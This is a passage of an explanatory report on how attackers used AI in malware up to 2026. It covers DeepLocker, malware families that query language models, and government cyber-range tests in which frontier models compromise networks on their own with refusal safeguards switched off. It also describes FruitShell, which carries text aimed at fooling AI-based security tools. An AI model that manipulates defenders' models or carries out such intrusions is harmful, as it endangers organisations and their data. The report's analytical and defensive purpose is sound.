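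Buchanan and colleagues did not expect their conclusion to hold indefinitely. They wrote that attackers' choices might change if existing methods of automation became less effective or machine learning became more accessible. They also thought it imprudent to rule out that, within a few years, attackers would have a usable attack-planning system that learned by trial and error.

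## What attackers did with AI from 2018 to 2026

No attack like DeepLocker had been publicly reported by 2021, the end of the two or three years Stoecklin had given. By December 2026 there still appeared to be no known case of attackers using a neural network to conceal whom their malware targeted. Attackers did turn to AI, as DiMaggio had been sure they would. The AI malware that researchers found from 2025 used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write code or choose the next step rather than to recognise a victim.

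### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

Three security teams, at Google, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, published findings on AI-using malware in 2025 and 2026. None described a program with a hidden trigger like DeepLocker's, but none had set out to find one. Cisco's team, Talos, searches for traces that language models leave in a program, including prompts (written instructions to a model) and the internet addresses of AI companies' services, as Markovic (2026) explained in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*. This kind of search could miss DeepLocker, which would contain neither trace because its network takes images as input instead of written instructions and runs entirely on the victim's machine.

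Recognising AI in malware is difficult even for an analyst who has the file. Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, said in November 2026 that in her current job she had not knowingly taken apart malware written entirely by AI. In the interview, Zorz's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), she listed clues such as tidy comments on every function, but compiling the code removes its comments. Kaye was discussing code written by AI. Malware with a model hidden inside would leave a different trace, a large block of weights, but many ordinary applications also contain models.

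How much the silence proves depends on how likely researchers were to notice an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that such attacks have and have not happened. If researchers had only a 10 percent chance of discovering and reporting them, then hearing nothing should lower the estimate only from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47 percent.

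If such an attack had a 90 percent chance of being discovered, the same lack of reports would lower the probability that one had happened to about 9 percent. IBM's scenario of millions of downloads is probably closer to this case, since mistaken activations would create victims who had all installed the same program. Researchers also discovered Gauss, although nobody could decrypt its payload. An attack sent to only a few dozen people in one organisation would be much harder to notice, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence against attacks on that scale.

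Attackers may also have had no use for the idea, as Buchanan and colleagues' argument about simpler tools would suggest.

### DeepLocker in research

Researchers took more interest in DeepLocker. Several papers discussed above analysed its design or cited it as an example of what AI could do for malware. Later laboratory studies, including *EvilModel* and *MalModel*, hid payloads in a model's weights.

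In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, a 2023 survey of the growing field of "offensive AI", Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues identified 32 ways AI could help an attacker and sorted them into seven groups. DeepLocker would belong to the stealth group. They also asked 35 people, 16 from universities and 19 from companies including IBM, which of these threats mattered most. The panel ranked social engineering first. This means tricking people, for example by phoning them in a cloned copy of a colleague's voice.

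Mirsky and colleagues also noted that copying a large neural network onto a company's machines, or running it there, could set off the systems that watch for unusual activity. DeepLocker has this problem to some degree, although people expect a video-conferencing program to be large and to use a lot of processing power.

### Malware that consults a language model

Until 2025, attackers mostly used AI to write better phishing messages, according to Geller's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025). Geller was reporting on *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 5 November 2025. It described five malware families (sets of programs that share much of their code) with what Google considered new AI capabilities. Google had detected these families during 2025 but gave no total for comparison, so the list doesn't show how common such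 malware was.

| Family | What it does | Part played by AI | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Gives an attacker remote control | Contains text meant to get past AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PromptFlux | Installs itself behind a decoy and tries to spread | Asks Google's Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Encrypts and copies files | Has a model write its scripts as it runs | Experimental |
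| PromptSteal | Collects documents and system details | Has a model write its commands | Observed in operations |
| QuietVault | Steals software developers' credentials | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

Google wrote in its summary that adversaries were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. That describes three of the five families, and one of the three, FruitShell, does not query a model; its AI-related text is aimed at the defenders' models. Geller went further and wrote that all five used AI "to reinvent themselves and hide from defenders". Only PromptFlux was built to rewrite its own code, and in the samples Google Threat Intelligence Group examined in detail, the developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new version. Google judged that PromptFlux could not yet break into a computer.

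PromptSteal was the most serious of the five. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, and Google said this was the first time it had seen malware querying a language model in live operations. The program was disguised as an image generator. While the user answered its questions, it used a model hosted by the company Hugging Face to generate commands for gathering details of the computer and copying office documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

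APT28's attack was real, but AI played a small part in it. The model generated commands that programmers have long been able to write themselves and put in the malware. Asking a model for the commands each time may vary their wording, which would make signatures less useful, but it also makes the malware depend on an outside service and on the model giving a usable answer. Google did not report how often the commands worked or what APT28 obtained with them.

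ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their own prototype rather than an attack. ESET had found the copy they uploaded to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. Two months later, Google still included PromptLock in its list but called it a proof of concept.

These programs use AI very differently from DeepLocker, whose small, specialised network is embedded in the malware and needs no internet connection. PromptSteal queries a language model that can produce commands for almost any purpose but runs on another company's computers. This arrangement does not quite fit either of IBM's two categories, because the model is neither in the malware nor among the attacker's own tools.

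The arrangement also gives up most of the secrecy that interested IBM. PromptSteal's instructions to the model were in plain English, so analysts could read which information it was meant to collect. AI companies can also cut the malware off from their models, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PromptFlux.

### How much of it reached victims

The confusion between research and crime seen with PromptLock also affects larger counts. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The samples came from its own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. It included any malware with AI in its workings, its delivery or merely its branding, even programs that secretly mined cryptocurrency and had "ChatGPT" in the file name.

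Only 12 of the 405, or 3 percent, appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations, copies that companies had uploaded to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI-themed name. Some of the demonstration ransomware directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can collect the money.

The 12 samples also had little in common with DeepLocker. Eight were versions of FunkSec, according to the study's list of samples, although its text counts seven. FunkSec is ransomware that several research teams think its makers wrote partly with a language model. Unit 42 thought the speed of development supported this, since a new version appeared almost every day in the first week of January 2025. The most widespread sample posed as a recipe finder and turned up in more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 did not describe any of the 12 as carrying a model, and it found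 no sign that the attackers had targeted particular organisations or industries.

Unit 42 concluded that the AI "does not evade detection" and that existing security products catch such malware by the usual means. This supports Kolochenko's confidence in existing defences, but only for malware that somebody had already identified, because Unit 42 looked for files on a list it had drawn up beforehand. The records from customers' computers also stop in June 2025, 14 months before the study came out. Google identified PromptSteal, the first malware known to query a language model in a real attack, that same June. Ukraine's computer emergency team, which calls it LameHug, reported it a month later. The 3 percent figure therefore covers a period that ended just as this kind of malware was first coming to light.

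Cisco Talos researchers searched malware from July 2025 onwards for traces of language models and sorted the results into three tiers. The lowest tier requires only some AI-related text in the file, the middle tier requires a combination of traces that suggests the AI does something, and the highest contains confirmed, named families. The researchers worked from descriptions of files without running the programs, so a place in the lower tiers does not prove that a program works.

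Their first published result was ClosedQuorum, a Windows program meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, called it the first publicly documented program of its kind to let language models direct it after it has infected a machine. It can consult up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google. Each model votes for one action from a short menu, such as stealing data or making the malware survive a restart, and the program carries out the action with the most votes. If the vote is tied, DeepSeek's choice takes priority.

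ClosedQuorum can choose its next step without orders from an attacker's server, an advantage Stoecklin had also claimed for DeepLocker. But ClosedQuorum has to contact up to four AI companies instead, and any of them could refuse its requests.

Fetterman had no confirmation that anyone had used ClosedQuorum against a victim, though traces in the file connected its developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud. Talos analyzed what the developer had built but never saw the whole system run, because the version in circulation had dummy values in place of the passwords for the AI services. It remains unknown whether four voting models would choose better than a simple fixed sequence of steps.

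Attackers gained more from AI outside malware itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, attackers were using AI to become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Kaye saw the same in advertising fraud, where campaigns that once used tens of fake apps now used hundreds. This fits Brundage and colleagues' 2018 forecast that attacks would become more frequent.

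### AI that carries out attacks itself

In 2018 IBM and its critics argued about AI's ability to hide malware. Neither side said much about using AI to break into systems, although Hodges's "entry-level" program, which tried one attack after another, was an early attempt to do so. Five years later Mirsky and colleagues still judged that AI was not mature enough to conduct an attack without human supervision, and that it helped mainly in the early stages.

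That judgement is now out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

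The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, covered a much harder range. The full paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the designers of Zero Energy had considered likely threats to the network and reviewed its security. They did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model could not succeed just by finding a planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

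GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face those safeguards, and a well-run company might notice an intruder within five hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the institute's harder ranges, still said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

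The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, "Elite".

Criminals have started to use AI in a similar way, with people still in charge. Cisco Talos described a Chinese-speaking group it calls UAT-10147, which uses AI agents to coordinate its work on web servers it has already broken into. The group also uses AI to write attack plans, automate exploits and develop malware.

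These results count heavily against Kolochenko's claim that AI would not invent substantially new hacking techniques. The claim was a reasonable description of the AI of 2018, which repeated or varied what people had taught it. In Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute reported, the models found routes that the designers had not deliberately put there. Those routes may still consist of familiar kinds of steps, and finding an unknown flaw is not the same as inventing a new class of attack. Even so, the claim would offer little reassurance, because a company can lose its data to a familiar kind of flaw that nobody had noticed. OpenAI no longer treats AI devising new techniques as a remote possibility. Its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical", includes models that can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against well-protected targets, and before releasing Astra the company said it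 could not rule out that the model belonged there.

An AI model that can compromise a company network might make DeepLocker more practical by making it much easier to break into a software company and tamper with its product. DeepLocker's own neural network did not help with that step. Such a model might equally make DeepLocker unnecessary, since an attacker could use it to break into the victim's network directly.
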